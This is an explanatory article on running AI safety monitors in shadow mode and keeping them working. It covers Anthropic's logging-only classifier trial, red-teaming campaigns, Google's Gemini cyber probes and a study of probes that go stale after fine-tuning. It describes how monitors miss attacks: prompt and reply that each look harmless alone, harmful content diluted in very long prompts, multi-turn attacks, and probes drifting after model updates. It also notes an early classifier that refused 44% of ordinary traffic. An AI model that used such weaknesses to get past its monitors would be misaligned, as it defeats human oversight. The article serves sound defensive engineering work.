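# Running AI safety monitors in shadow mode so that unused ones keep working

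## What shadow mode is and why an idle monitor stops working

A safety monitor is a system that reads a language model's inputs, outputs or internal states and scores them for a safety concern, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. AI labs use monitors to block dangerous replies and alert staff. A lab may build a monitor but not switch it on, because the people who run the product worry about false alarms or added delay, or have no opinion yet. The monitor then stays unused in the codebase until somebody decides whether to switch it on.

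Meanwhile the lab keeps replacing the model. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the change log for developers who build on Claude models, list four versions of Claude Opus in a little over five months: 4.7 on 16 April, 4.8 on 28 May, 5 on 24 July and 5.5 on 22 September. A team that finished a monitor for Opus 4.7 in late April and got permission to use it in October would be attaching it to a model three releases newer. The monitor can fail at that point even if its code hasn't changed, because the things around it have. Programmers call this kind of gradual failure bit rot.

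One remedy is shadow mode, also called logging-only mode, in which the team runs the monitor on real traffic and records its decisions but doesn't act on them. This takes computing power, data access and staff time, which are scarce on a small safety team, and the lab may never adopt the monitor. Whether shadow mode is worthwhile depends on which failures it would reveal.

### One request, three settings

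A monitor has a data feed, a scoring step and an action. The data feed collects the prompt, the reply or the internal states and converts them to the format the scoring step uses. The scoring step gives each item a numerical score and flags the item if the score is at or above a threshold. The action is what happens after a flag, such as withholding the reply or alerting a person.

Engineers control such a system with a feature flag, a setting that switches deployed code on, off or to logging only, without a new release. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, advises generally keeping flags for unfinished features no longer than a week or two, but says a few emergency switches may stay for years. A monitor that waits months for a decision fits neither pattern well, which may be part of why nobody maintains it.

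Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a script that scans a network for open ports. Either a system administrator or an intruder might want this. The monitor would score the request at 0.86, above its threshold of 0.80.

When the flag is off, the request reaches the monitor's code, which returns a default answer, "allow". The feed collects nothing and the scorer does not run. When the flag is set to logging only, the feed gathers the request, the scorer computes 0.86, and the monitor records that it would have flagged the item. It still returns "allow", and the user gets an ordinary reply. Under enforcement, the feed and the scorer do the same work, but the monitor's decision takes effect, so the lab withholds the reply or a reviewer gets an alert.

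Shadow mode therefore runs the feed and the scorer but does not test the action. This is a risk because outages at Cloudflare and Google Cloud began with switches or code that failed on first use.

A team can still learn a lot from the logs. *Shadow mode deployments* (nlathia, 2020) describes a team with text classifiers that were meant to trigger automatic answers to customers. The training data was old and its labels were unreliable. The team shipped the classifiers in shadow mode, sent no automatic answers, and had staff grade a sample of the logged decisions. Within days, the team knew how often the classifiers were right on current conversations.

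*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor in a working system of AI agents. One of its rules looks for repeated boilerplate, a sign of fabricated content. On its first day in shadow mode, the rule flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources repeat for good reason. If the rule had been enforced, this false alarm would have recurred daily. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the 26-day trial that followed produced no flags. The lack of flags is evidence only about false alarms. To assess whether the rule could catch real fabrications, the developers had to rely on an offline test, in which the monitor caught all six cases.

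### Canary releases, A/B tests, replay and dark launches

Several other techniques resemble shadow mode, and engineers mix up the names. A canary release gives a change to a few users first, such as a random 1% in Hodgson's example. If the change is a monitor, it blocks replies for those users, so the team needs permission that it lacks. An A/B test also splits users into groups, but to compare two variants. *Canary Release* (2014), an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, notes that an A/B test can need days to reach statistical significance, whereas engineers want a canary's result in minutes or hours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places shadow mode before canary releases and A/B tests because the existing controller still makes every decision.

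Replay means running a monitor on a stored set of prompts after a model update, instead of on live traffic. It takes few resources, and staff need to label the prompts only once for each replay to show how many harmful items the monitor still catches. Live traffic rarely comes with labels. But replay doesn't test the live feed, and stored prompts become outdated. Replay can also fail without anyone noticing. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that if developers replay stored conversations through a different account, the service will drop the model's recorded reasoning and the request will still succeed.

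Google's *Canarying Releases* describes traffic teeing, in which engineers copy live requests to a second system and discard its responses. A team could run a shadow monitor this way. The copied traffic is representative, but teeing is more complicated to set up than an ordinary canary, and the two systems can interfere with each other if they share something such as a cache.

Well before labs had language models to monitor, large websites used dark launches, which put new software under real load before users can see any effect of it. In 2008 Facebook was about to give a chat service to some 70 million people almost overnight. Keeping every user informed of which friends were online or idle was heavier work for the servers than sending messages, according to Facebook (2008), and a naive design would notify every friend at each change. So before the launch, ordinary Facebook pages connected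 to the chat servers, queried them for who was online and simulated sending messages, without showing chat on the screen. The engineers' timeline, reproduced by the messaging-software company ProcessOne (2025), puts the start of this testing in February, the first real message on 6 April and the full roll-out on 23 April.

The rehearsal missed a limit in the load balancers, the devices that spread connections across servers. Facebook (2009) later recounted that the engineers had assumed there was no limit, but each load balancer began to reset connections above a certain number. Browsers then reconnected in a rush, and the cycle started again. At first this happened only at peak hours, but the outages grew more frequent over the following weeks as more people used chat. A silent run tests only the conditions that occur while it runs, which is a reason not to stop a shadow monitor after one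 clean month.

Facebook wanted to know whether its servers would hold up, while a team running a monitor in shadow mode mostly wants to know whether the monitor's decisions are good. The two aims can overlap. *Dark Launching* (2020) mentions running old and new code side by side and comparing their results while users see only one answer. It also criticizes the current use of "dark launch" to mean a canary release.

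### Error rates and activation probes

A team needs two rates to judge those decisions. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags. The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of harmful items that it flags. The invented counts below show one monitor, with one threshold, on the same labelled requests before and after a model update.

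| | Flagged, of 100 harmful | Flagged, of 10,000 harmless | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 | 100 | 80% | 1% |
| After the update | 95 | 1,500 | 95% | 15% |

The monitor now catches 95 real cases of harm instead of 80, but a reviewer has to find them among 1,595 flags instead of 180 and will probably give up reading the flags.

A third measure, AUROC, hides this problem. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so it does not depend on the threshold. Suppose two harmful items score 0.80 and 0.40, and three harmless ones score 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10. The harmful item scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If every score rises by 0.15, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but the harmless item that scored 0.50 now scores 0.65 and sets off an alarm at a threshold of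 0.60. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports a real case. When the researchers moved a monitor from the base version of Mistral-7B, an open language model, to the version tuned to follow instructions, the false-positive rate at an unchanged threshold rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by 0.0058.

The monitor in that experiment was an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest design. The probe multiplies each token's activations x by a learned list of weights w and averages the results over all n tokens. It then adds a constant b and applies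 a function σ that squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ( (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b )

Using a second language model as the monitor could double the cost of serving each request. A probe adds very little to that cost because it reuses activations the main model has already computed. The drawback is that training fits the probe's weights to one particular model's activations.

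### How an unchanged monitor fails

Bit rot in a monitor mainly happens when log formats, prompt templates, internal states or user traffic change, dependencies are retired, permissions lapse, or owners leave. Some of these problems raise an error, but others leave the monitor running and make its scores less meaningful. Anthropic's public documentation has dated examples of several, but a lab's own monitor reads internal systems, which probably change with less notice.

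A format change can cause an error or go unnoticed. A request that tries to turn off the reasoning of Claude Opus 5.5 gets a "400" (bad request) error, which a developer will notice quickly. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the same release also moved the short notes that the model writes between tool calls (steps such as running code) into a field whose text is empty by default, without making any request fail. A monitor that scanned those notes for signs of trouble would keep producing scores, but from empty text. On 24 September, Anthropic also blanked the file names and titles in an activity log for its corporate customers, including in earlier entries, so a replay of old entries would lack them too.

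Changing a prompt template, the fixed text that an application wraps around a user's message, can disrupt a monitor without raising an error. The probes tested in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) read the activations at the last token of the formatted prompt. If a product team adds a line to the end of its template, such a probe reads a different token. A change in how the model splits text into tokens can also reduce what a monitor covers. Claude Sonnet 5 produces about 30% more tokens from the same text than its predecessor, so a monitor that reads a fixed number of the model's tokens would cover almost a quarter less of each conversation.

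When the internal states change, the probe's multiplication fails with an error if the new model's activation lists have a different length. If the length stays the same, as it does after fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), the probe still returns a score. A monitor is stale if it still runs but has become less accurate because the model it monitors has changed. Duan found that fine-tuning often makes probes stale and that compressing a model seldom does. Some probes were built for models that have since been retired. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which Anthropic researchers presented in January, reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic retired from its developer platform in June.

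Changes in user traffic can make a monitor less accurate without raising an error. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes classifiers whose verdicts degrade as usage evolves and attackers adapt, and Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. According to *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a classifier's accuracy can fall from 95% to 80% without any signal until labels arrive, and in production they seldom arrive promptly. Shadow mode helps partly, because the log will show a jump in flags, but somebody must still grade a sample to find out whether the users changed or the monitor went wrong.

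Retired dependencies usually cause an error. A monitor that uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade transcripts has received a "404 not found" error since 30 November 2026, when Anthropic retired that model. But a monitor whose flag is off sends no requests, so the error never appears. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that customers with active deployments of a retiring model will get an email, but a monitor that has been idle for months may well not count as an active deployment. Some removals don't return an error even when the monitor sends requests. When Anthropic dropped the fast mode of Opus 4.6 in June, requests for it ran at normal speed, which could push a monitor past its time limit.

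Permissions lapse in a similar way. Anthropic's personal access keys stop working when an organisation removes the linked account, so a monitor that runs on an engineer's key loses access when the engineer leaves. This raises an error, but a shadow monitor must never disturb the product, so its code will usually catch the error, log it and let the request pass.

When a monitor's owner leaves, nothing raises an error, and failures that someone would have noticed can go unnoticed. For example, Anthropic sends its warning about an expiring key to the person who created the key. The owner also takes away knowledge such as why the threshold is 0.80 and which flags were familiar false alarms. A successor can still see in a shadow log when the flags stopped or doubled, provided the log also counts the items the monitor read. Without that count, a week with nothing to flag looks the same as a week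 when the monitor received no input.

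## Tests on live traffic: Anthropic's logging-only classifier and Google's Gemini probes

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran a safety monitor in shadow mode on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, screening exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The results, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, show what a team can learn from a log of flags and why Anthropic needed a separate, far more laborious test to find out whether the monitor caught dangerous requests.

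Anthropic ran the monitor silently as a trial before adoption, not to keep a shelved monitor working. Earlier classifiers of the same family were already blocking replies in its products, as Anthropic explained when it activated its stricter ASL-3 protections, and the researchers wanted a cheaper successor. The trial is therefore evidence of what a month in shadow mode can measure, but not of whether years of it would be worthwhile. It also did not test how well a probe works after a model update. A similar design has since gone into use. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the cyber safeguards of Claude Opus 5 consist of a probe on all traffic and a language-model classifier behind it. Fourteen researchers worked on the infrastructure for the trial, which few small safety teams could match.

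### The 2025 system

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about what Claude may and may not help with, and had a language model generate harmful and harmless examples from it. They used these examples to train two language models as classifiers, one to read the user's prompt and the other to read Claude's reply as it appeared.

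Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, by the researchers' estimate. None found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. The attacks would not have revealed this, because attackers don't send ordinary requests.

The researchers then expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and switched to a smaller model. They tested the new version by replaying 5,000 stored Claude.ai conversations rather than running it in shadow mode. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than for the same model without classifiers, and running the model cost 23.7% more. The difference in refusals, about 19 conversations, was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's announcement of the system.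 This version covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same methods to the wider set of weapons, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

### A probe with a second classifier behind it

Attackers could get past the two separate classifiers by arranging an exchange so that the prompt and the reply each looked harmless alone. Anthropic's researchers replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the prompt. It withstood attacks better but needed 50% more compute, and much of the later work went into reducing that.

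In the final system, a linear probe, which computes its score as a weighted sum, screens every exchange while Claude is writing. It smooths the score over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. The researchers' earlier experiments used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, and the shadow run used one on Sonnet 4.5. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the researchers estimated that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

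If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which the researchers fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores z (the totals before σ squeezes them):

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe gives an exchange a score of 2, which suggests a problem, and the classifier gives it −4, which suggests it is fine. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, which σ turns into 0.33. With a threshold of 0.50, the system would let the reply through. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The first stage can also be oversensitive, since a false alarm there uses some computing power but the user never notices.

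### Results of the month in shadow mode

The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. That is about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags per million exchanges.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a blog post about the work, compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% of the 2025 system and reports a drop of 87%. The two figures measure different things. The 0.38% was a rise in refusals on a small stored sample, under rules about chemical weapons. The 0.05% was a share of live queries over a month, under rules about four kinds of weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has a closer comparison, with production figures for four systems:

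| System | Compute, with last generation = 100 | Share of production traffic refused | High-risk weaknesses found by red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate classifiers for prompt and reply) | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

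By this measure, the new system flagged about a third less than the last generation, but 30% to 40% more than the two intermediate designs. Differences in traffic may explain part of this, because the systems guarded different Claude models at different times. An appendix describes the refusal rates as covering the first week after deployment, whereas the main text gives 0.05% for the whole month.

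The 3.5% in the compute column is a percentage of the compute used by the last-generation classifiers, not of the compute used to run Claude. If the older classifiers added 23.7% to Claude's compute, as in the 2025 paper, the new ones would add 3.5% of 23.7%, or about 0.8%. This is consistent with the roughly 1% that Anthropic gives for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

The blog post calls the month a "deployment" with a refusal rate of 0.05% "on harmless queries". That wording is loose, because a system in shadow mode refuses nothing, and a flag rate alone doesn't show which flagged queries were harmless. Still, requests for help with such weapons are presumably so rare that nearly all the flags were false alarms, which would make 0.05% a good estimate of the false-positive rate, if anything slightly too high.

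### How much traffic a flag rate requires

The precision of a flag rate depends on the number of flags, and a rate of 0.05% produces few of them. If a log contains k independent flags, chance typically moves the count by about √k. The 95% margin of error is 1.96√k, or 1.96/√k as a share of the count. To get that share down to 10%, a team needs k = (1.96/0.1)², or about 384 flags. At one flag per 2,000 exchanges, that takes about 770,000 exchanges.

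A product with 10,000 exchanges a day would need eleven weeks to collect them, while one with a million a day would need less than a day. A rougher estimate needs far fewer exchanges. About 31,000 would yield some 15 flags, enough to estimate the rate to within about half its value. A product manager could then see that the monitor would interrupt about one exchange in 2,000, not one in 200.

These calculations assume the exchanges are independent, but they often aren't. A single customer whose software sends the same template thousands of times could produce hundreds of flags, so a team should also count how many customers the flags come from.

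Small samples are of little use for measuring rates this low. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the 5,000 conversations that Anthropic used in 2025 would produce two or three flags on average, with an 8% chance of none. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* reports no false alarms in 150 harmless queries, but its 95% confidence interval still reached 2.5%, fifty times the rate in Anthropic's shadow run.

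The escalation rate is easier to measure because escalations are common. About 6,600 exchanges are enough to measure a rate of 5.5% to within a tenth of its value. The rate determines how often the more compute-intensive second classifier runs, so a team can use a short period in shadow mode to estimate how much compute a two-stage monitor would need.

Once a team knows the normal flag rate, it can also use the log to help check that the monitor still works. At a million exchanges a day, chance alone would usually keep the daily count between about 456 and 544 flags. Real traffic varies more than that, but a day with 20 flags or 3,000 would be a reason to look for a fault.

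### Missed cases leave no trace

Shadow mode is much worse at measuring the detection rate. If 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 90% of those, it will flag 9 of the 10 harmful exchanges in a million. At Anthropic's rate, the log would hold about 500 flags in total, so fewer than 2% of them would be correct. Reviewers could find the nine by grading every flag, but they would miss the tenth because they have no reason to read the other 999,500 or so exchanges.

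Suppose the monitor deteriorates and catches only half of the harmful exchanges. The log then has 5 true flags instead of 9, and total flags fall from 500 to 496. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 22, so nobody would notice a drop of 4.

Grading the flags more carefully doesn't solve this. *Regime-Conditional Verification* points out that a wrong "unsafe" verdict is always a false alarm and a wrong "safe" verdict is always a missed violation. Reviewers who read only flagged exchanges will therefore find no missed violations. To find those, they would have to read unflagged exchanges, about a million for each one they could expect to find. They could start with the 54,500 exchanges that the probe escalated and the second stage cleared, where missed violations are probably more common, but this would leave out any violation the probe didn't escalate.

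A log with no flags is even less informative. When the developers in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* switched their monitor from shadow mode to enforcement, it raised no flags in 12 days. They had committed beforehand to reporting its precision, the share of flags that are correct, as undefined in that case, because calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. Without that commitment, they might have been tempted to report a perfect record.

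### Why Anthropic paid people to attack the system

Anthropic's evidence on detection came from red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a safeguard so that its developers can learn from the attempts. Red-teamers make many harmful requests, and the developers know what they are trying to obtain. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. If 1 in 100,000 exchanges in live traffic is harmful, it would take about 20 billion exchanges to collect that many harmful ones.

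The red-teamers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered them up to $35,000. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk weakness if it got the model to answer more than five questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The red-teamers found one such weakness, after 30 hours, and nobody got all eight answers.

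The final system had the lowest rate of weaknesses per attempt, but a single finding is weak evidence that it is the strongest. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 findings on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Anthropic had also changed four of the eight questions and the payment scheme since the earlier campaigns. Outside the bounty programme, expert testers found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier design just before the final one. Anthropic says government testers have found weaknesses in its classifiers both before and after deployment, so a detection rate measured once may not hold for long.

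Red-teaming also tests the action that follows a flag. Shadow mode leaves that action out, so it can't expose errors in it. In the 2025 programme, one tester seemed to have beaten the classifiers completely, but Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had flagged the content correctly and a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through to the user.

### Planted test prompts

Few teams can run a red-teaming campaign every month. Between campaigns, staff can send planted test prompts, which are harmful requests, through the normal product to check that the monitor flags them. Because staff know how many they sent, they can calculate a detection rate from the log.

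Suppose they send 20 such prompts a day to a monitor that normally flags 90% of them, and investigate whenever it flags fewer than 15. If the detection rate hasn't changed, they will get a false alarm on about 1% of days. If it has dropped to 50%, they will have about a 98% chance of catching the drop on the first day. The million ordinary exchanges in the earlier example could not reveal the same drop.

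Planted prompts can also show that a monitor isn't running at all. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers for biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with its models, from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a feature flag intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms. The classifiers were still off there during the December shadow run, so that run's flag rate covered only the traffic that reached the monitor. If someone had sent one planted prompt through a contractor's account and checked the log, they would have found it missing and discovered the problem.

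Instead, Anthropic had to search the transcripts afterwards. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people sent in those eleven months and got 1,197 high-risk transcripts. Of these, 757 came from its own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 remained. Staff read the 62 and a sample of the rest and found no clearly concerning misuse, which suggests that real cases can be rare, at least among contractors. A lab can search this way only if it has kept the transcripts and can pay for a second model to read them.

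Planted prompts should enter by every route that customers use, since a test that calls the scorer directly would have missed the contractor gap. They also need a label that is visible to the team but hidden from the monitor, so that they don't distort the flag rate. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* reports a similar problem, in which the developers' own automated tests added invented failures to the production records about three times a day for roughly two months before the developers noticed.

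Staff should decide beforehand whether the monitor should flag a planted prompt that the main model refuses, since that exchange contains a harmful request but no harmful answer. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports that monitors flag a large share of users whose harmful request the model was about to decline. To measure missed harm, a team would need some planted exchanges in which the model complies, and it should run these from a test account and discard the replies.

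The main limitation of planted prompts is that staff can plant only the kinds of request they have thought of. The rules in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* caught the six known fabrications offline but missed all four examples of new kinds. A daily test that repeated the six would have produced a perfect score every time. Planted prompts work well for detecting when a monitor has become worse, but they can't show how it would do against a new attack, so a team should add examples whenever red-teamers find one.

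### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

Google DeepMind's work on probes for Gemini shows how a monitor can do well on one kind of prompt and fail on another. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is difficult because defenders and attackers ask similar questions.

The researchers trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short: 1,928 attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. They tested the probes on nine kinds of data. The harmless kinds included everyday coding requests, legitimate security questions, and real requests with whole code repositories added, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The harmful kinds included short, long and multi-turn attacks, as well as known and newly written jailbreaks. To keep the test fair, the researchers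 removed 1,711 of 2,147 long attack prompts that overlapped with the training data. They also took ordinary traffic for training from one Google product and for testing from another.

The simple averaging probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones.

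Averaging fails on long prompts because the harmless tokens drown out the harmful ones. If each token in a harmful request scores 10 and every other token scores −1, a 100-token prompt with 50 harmful tokens averages 4.5, and the probe raises an alarm. If the same 50 tokens are in a 900,000-token prompt, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

The remedy is to score a prompt by its worst passage instead of its average. The probe the researchers selected slides a window of 10 tokens along the prompt, calculates a weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest average. In the example, that would be 10 for both prompts. The probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts, although its training data included no long prompts.

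Windows matter because a long prompt has many tokens, any of which could get a stray high score. Some of the researchers' other designs kept only the highest-scoring single tokens, and one of these missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts. The researchers also trained an attention probe directly on long prompts, and it missed only 1.34% of long attacks. But the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the chips' memory, and training cost 22 times as much.

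Like Anthropic's system, Google's puts a language model behind the probe. Anthropic's escalates everything above a threshold, whereas Google's relies on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high and passes the uncertain cases in between to a Gemini model prompted to classify them. A cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors, by a weighted measure, than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of uncertainty were wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

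Detecting attacks by determined people remains an unsolved problem. The selected probe missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns and 42.46% of the newly written jailbreaks. Flash on its own missed 13.51% and 20.65%, respectively. The researchers examined only what users send, not the model's replies. Their findings informed the misuse probes Google now runs in Gemini products.

### Why a good test score does not replace live traffic

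Google's researchers chose each probe's threshold using a weighted sum of its errors: 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack and 2 for a false alarm on a legitimate security question. This score is useful for comparing probes, but a product team can't use it to work out how many users a probe would interrupt, because that depends on what users ask.

The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.71% of short, legitimate security questions. If security questions make up 2% of a product's harmless traffic and ordinary coding the rest, the overall false-positive rate is about 0.8%, or roughly 8,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts. If they make up 20%, the rate is about 1.9%, or roughly 19,000 false alarms per million. A team can learn its product's mix from live traffic, and it can measure the resulting rate directly by running the probe in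 shadow mode.

Anthropic's figures show the same effect. Its researchers set the thresholds of the last-generation system and the single exchange classifier so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the last-generation system refused 0.073% and the single exchange classifier 0.038%. Both rates were below the benchmark rate, and one was nearly twice the other. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* likewise cautions against taking its AUROC figures as evidence that the monitors are ready to block real traffic.

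A rate measured on live traffic for one kind of harm doesn't carry over to another either. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 as a safety margin, so a rate of 0.05% for weapons is little help in predicting the rate for a cyber monitor.

Live samples also have gaps, often because of privacy rules. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new models would misbehave. Most of the work had to exclude business customers, temporary chats, programming traffic and anyone who had not agreed to the use of their data. A shadow monitor with similar limits would give a precise flag rate, but for a different group of users from the one it would cover if the lab later switched it on for everybody.

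Live traffic can't replace the test set. In tests, Google's attention probe flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 0.0% of long harmless ones, but it missed seven out of eight long attacks. A team running it in shadow mode on long prompts would have seen an almost empty log and might have mistaken that for success.

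## Monitors left unchanged while the model is fine-tuned or compressed

Planted prompts can reveal that a monitor has stopped catching harmful requests after a model update. If a small team also knew which updates were likely to cause this, it could concentrate its checks on those. Duan studied this question for activation probes by training them on one version of a model, freezing them, and testing them on altered versions.

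The study used two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and four kinds of probe, each for a different monitoring task. The first detected harmful requests, and the second detected personal data. The third, for refusals, distinguished requests that a model should refuse from safe ones with similar wording. The fourth distinguished high-stakes from low-stakes situations in text that Duan generated from templates. Each task had up to 1,000 examples, 30% of which were used for testing.

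Duan tested twelve kinds of update. Five compressed the model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Seven used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Duan trained adapters for general instructions, for safety and for removing personal data, and tested each one both as a separate add-on and merged into the model. The last update, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on top of a model already compressed to 4 bits.

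The probes read one of six layers, and for each layer there were five probes trained on different subsamples. Each combination is one test cell:

2 models × 4 tasks × 12 updates × 6 layers × 5 probes = 2,880 cells

Three of the compressed versions didn't exist for Gemma, which left 2,520.

### Compression rarely matters, fine-tuning often does

Duan set two failure criteria before the full run. A "big drop" is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05. An "operational failure" is an AUROC below 0.70 after the update, which Duan considers unusable. All the probes had started at 0.75 or higher.

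| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The gap between quantization and fine-tuning held for every threshold for a big drop from 0.03 to 0.07, with big drops in under 7% of cases for quantization and over 35% for fine-tuning. This is probably because engineers design quantization to keep the model's outputs the same, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change them.

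The cells are far from independent, though. Separate and merged adapters failed in almost exactly the same places. This shows that the new weights caused the failures, not the way the model is served, but it also means that the 720 merged cells add little further evidence.

The 0.70 criterion is lenient. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts both follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 catches only about 6% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Many probes that pass Duan's criterion would therefore be of little use to a team that can tolerate few false alarms.

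### Differences between tasks

The probes for personal data were by far the most fragile. The percentages in this table cover all twelve updates, including compression.

| Task | Median AUROC before | Big drops | Unusable | Median change in detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% | −10.0 points |
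| High stakes | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% | −11.7 points |
| Refusals | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% | −3.3 points |

A third of each task's cells involved only compression, which caused 16 big drops in the whole study. So at least 82% of the personal-data cells that involved fine-tuning had a big drop. This may be partly because two of the seven fine-tuning updates retrained how the model handles personal data. These probes also started closest to 0.70, so they needed the smallest decline to reach it.

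The high-stakes probes show why a team shouldn't look at AUROC alone. Their median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of positive cases they caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points.

The order of the tasks may not hold elsewhere. Refusal was the safest task in Duan's study, where the probes used XSTest, a public test set that pairs unsafe requests with safe ones containing the same alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained ordinary probes on the same test set and the same Qwen2.5-7B model. After they fine-tuned the model to refuse harmful requests, using only 256 or 512 examples, the probes lost 0.048 to 0.081 AUROC. The 7.9% in the table therefore isn't a good reason for a team with a refusal monitor to skip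 the check.

### The information survives but the probe reads in the wrong direction

Each activation is a list of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show what goes wrong. Suppose each prompt is a point on a plane. Harmful prompts are centered at (2, 0) and harmless ones at (−2, 0), and both groups have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe uses only the horizontal position. Because the centers are 4 units apart, its AUROC is 0.998.

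Now fine-tuning rotates all the points by 60 degrees around the centre of the sheet. The harmful prompts lie around (1, 1.73) and the harmless ones around (−1, −1.73). The groups are still 4 units apart, but only 2 units apart horizontally, so the old probe's AUROC falls to 0.92. A new probe along the rotated direction would again score 0.998.

If this explanation is right, retraining a probe on the updated model should restore its accuracy. Duan did this for 42 cells, and the median retrained probe recovered 98.1% of the loss. Three safety adapters trained independently gave similar results, so one unlucky training run doesn't explain the damage. Probes that read the model's reply lost more than those that read the prompt (0.082 against 0.030), though this comparison covered only 12 cells. The difference matters for monitors such as Anthropic's, which score a reply while the model is writing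 it.

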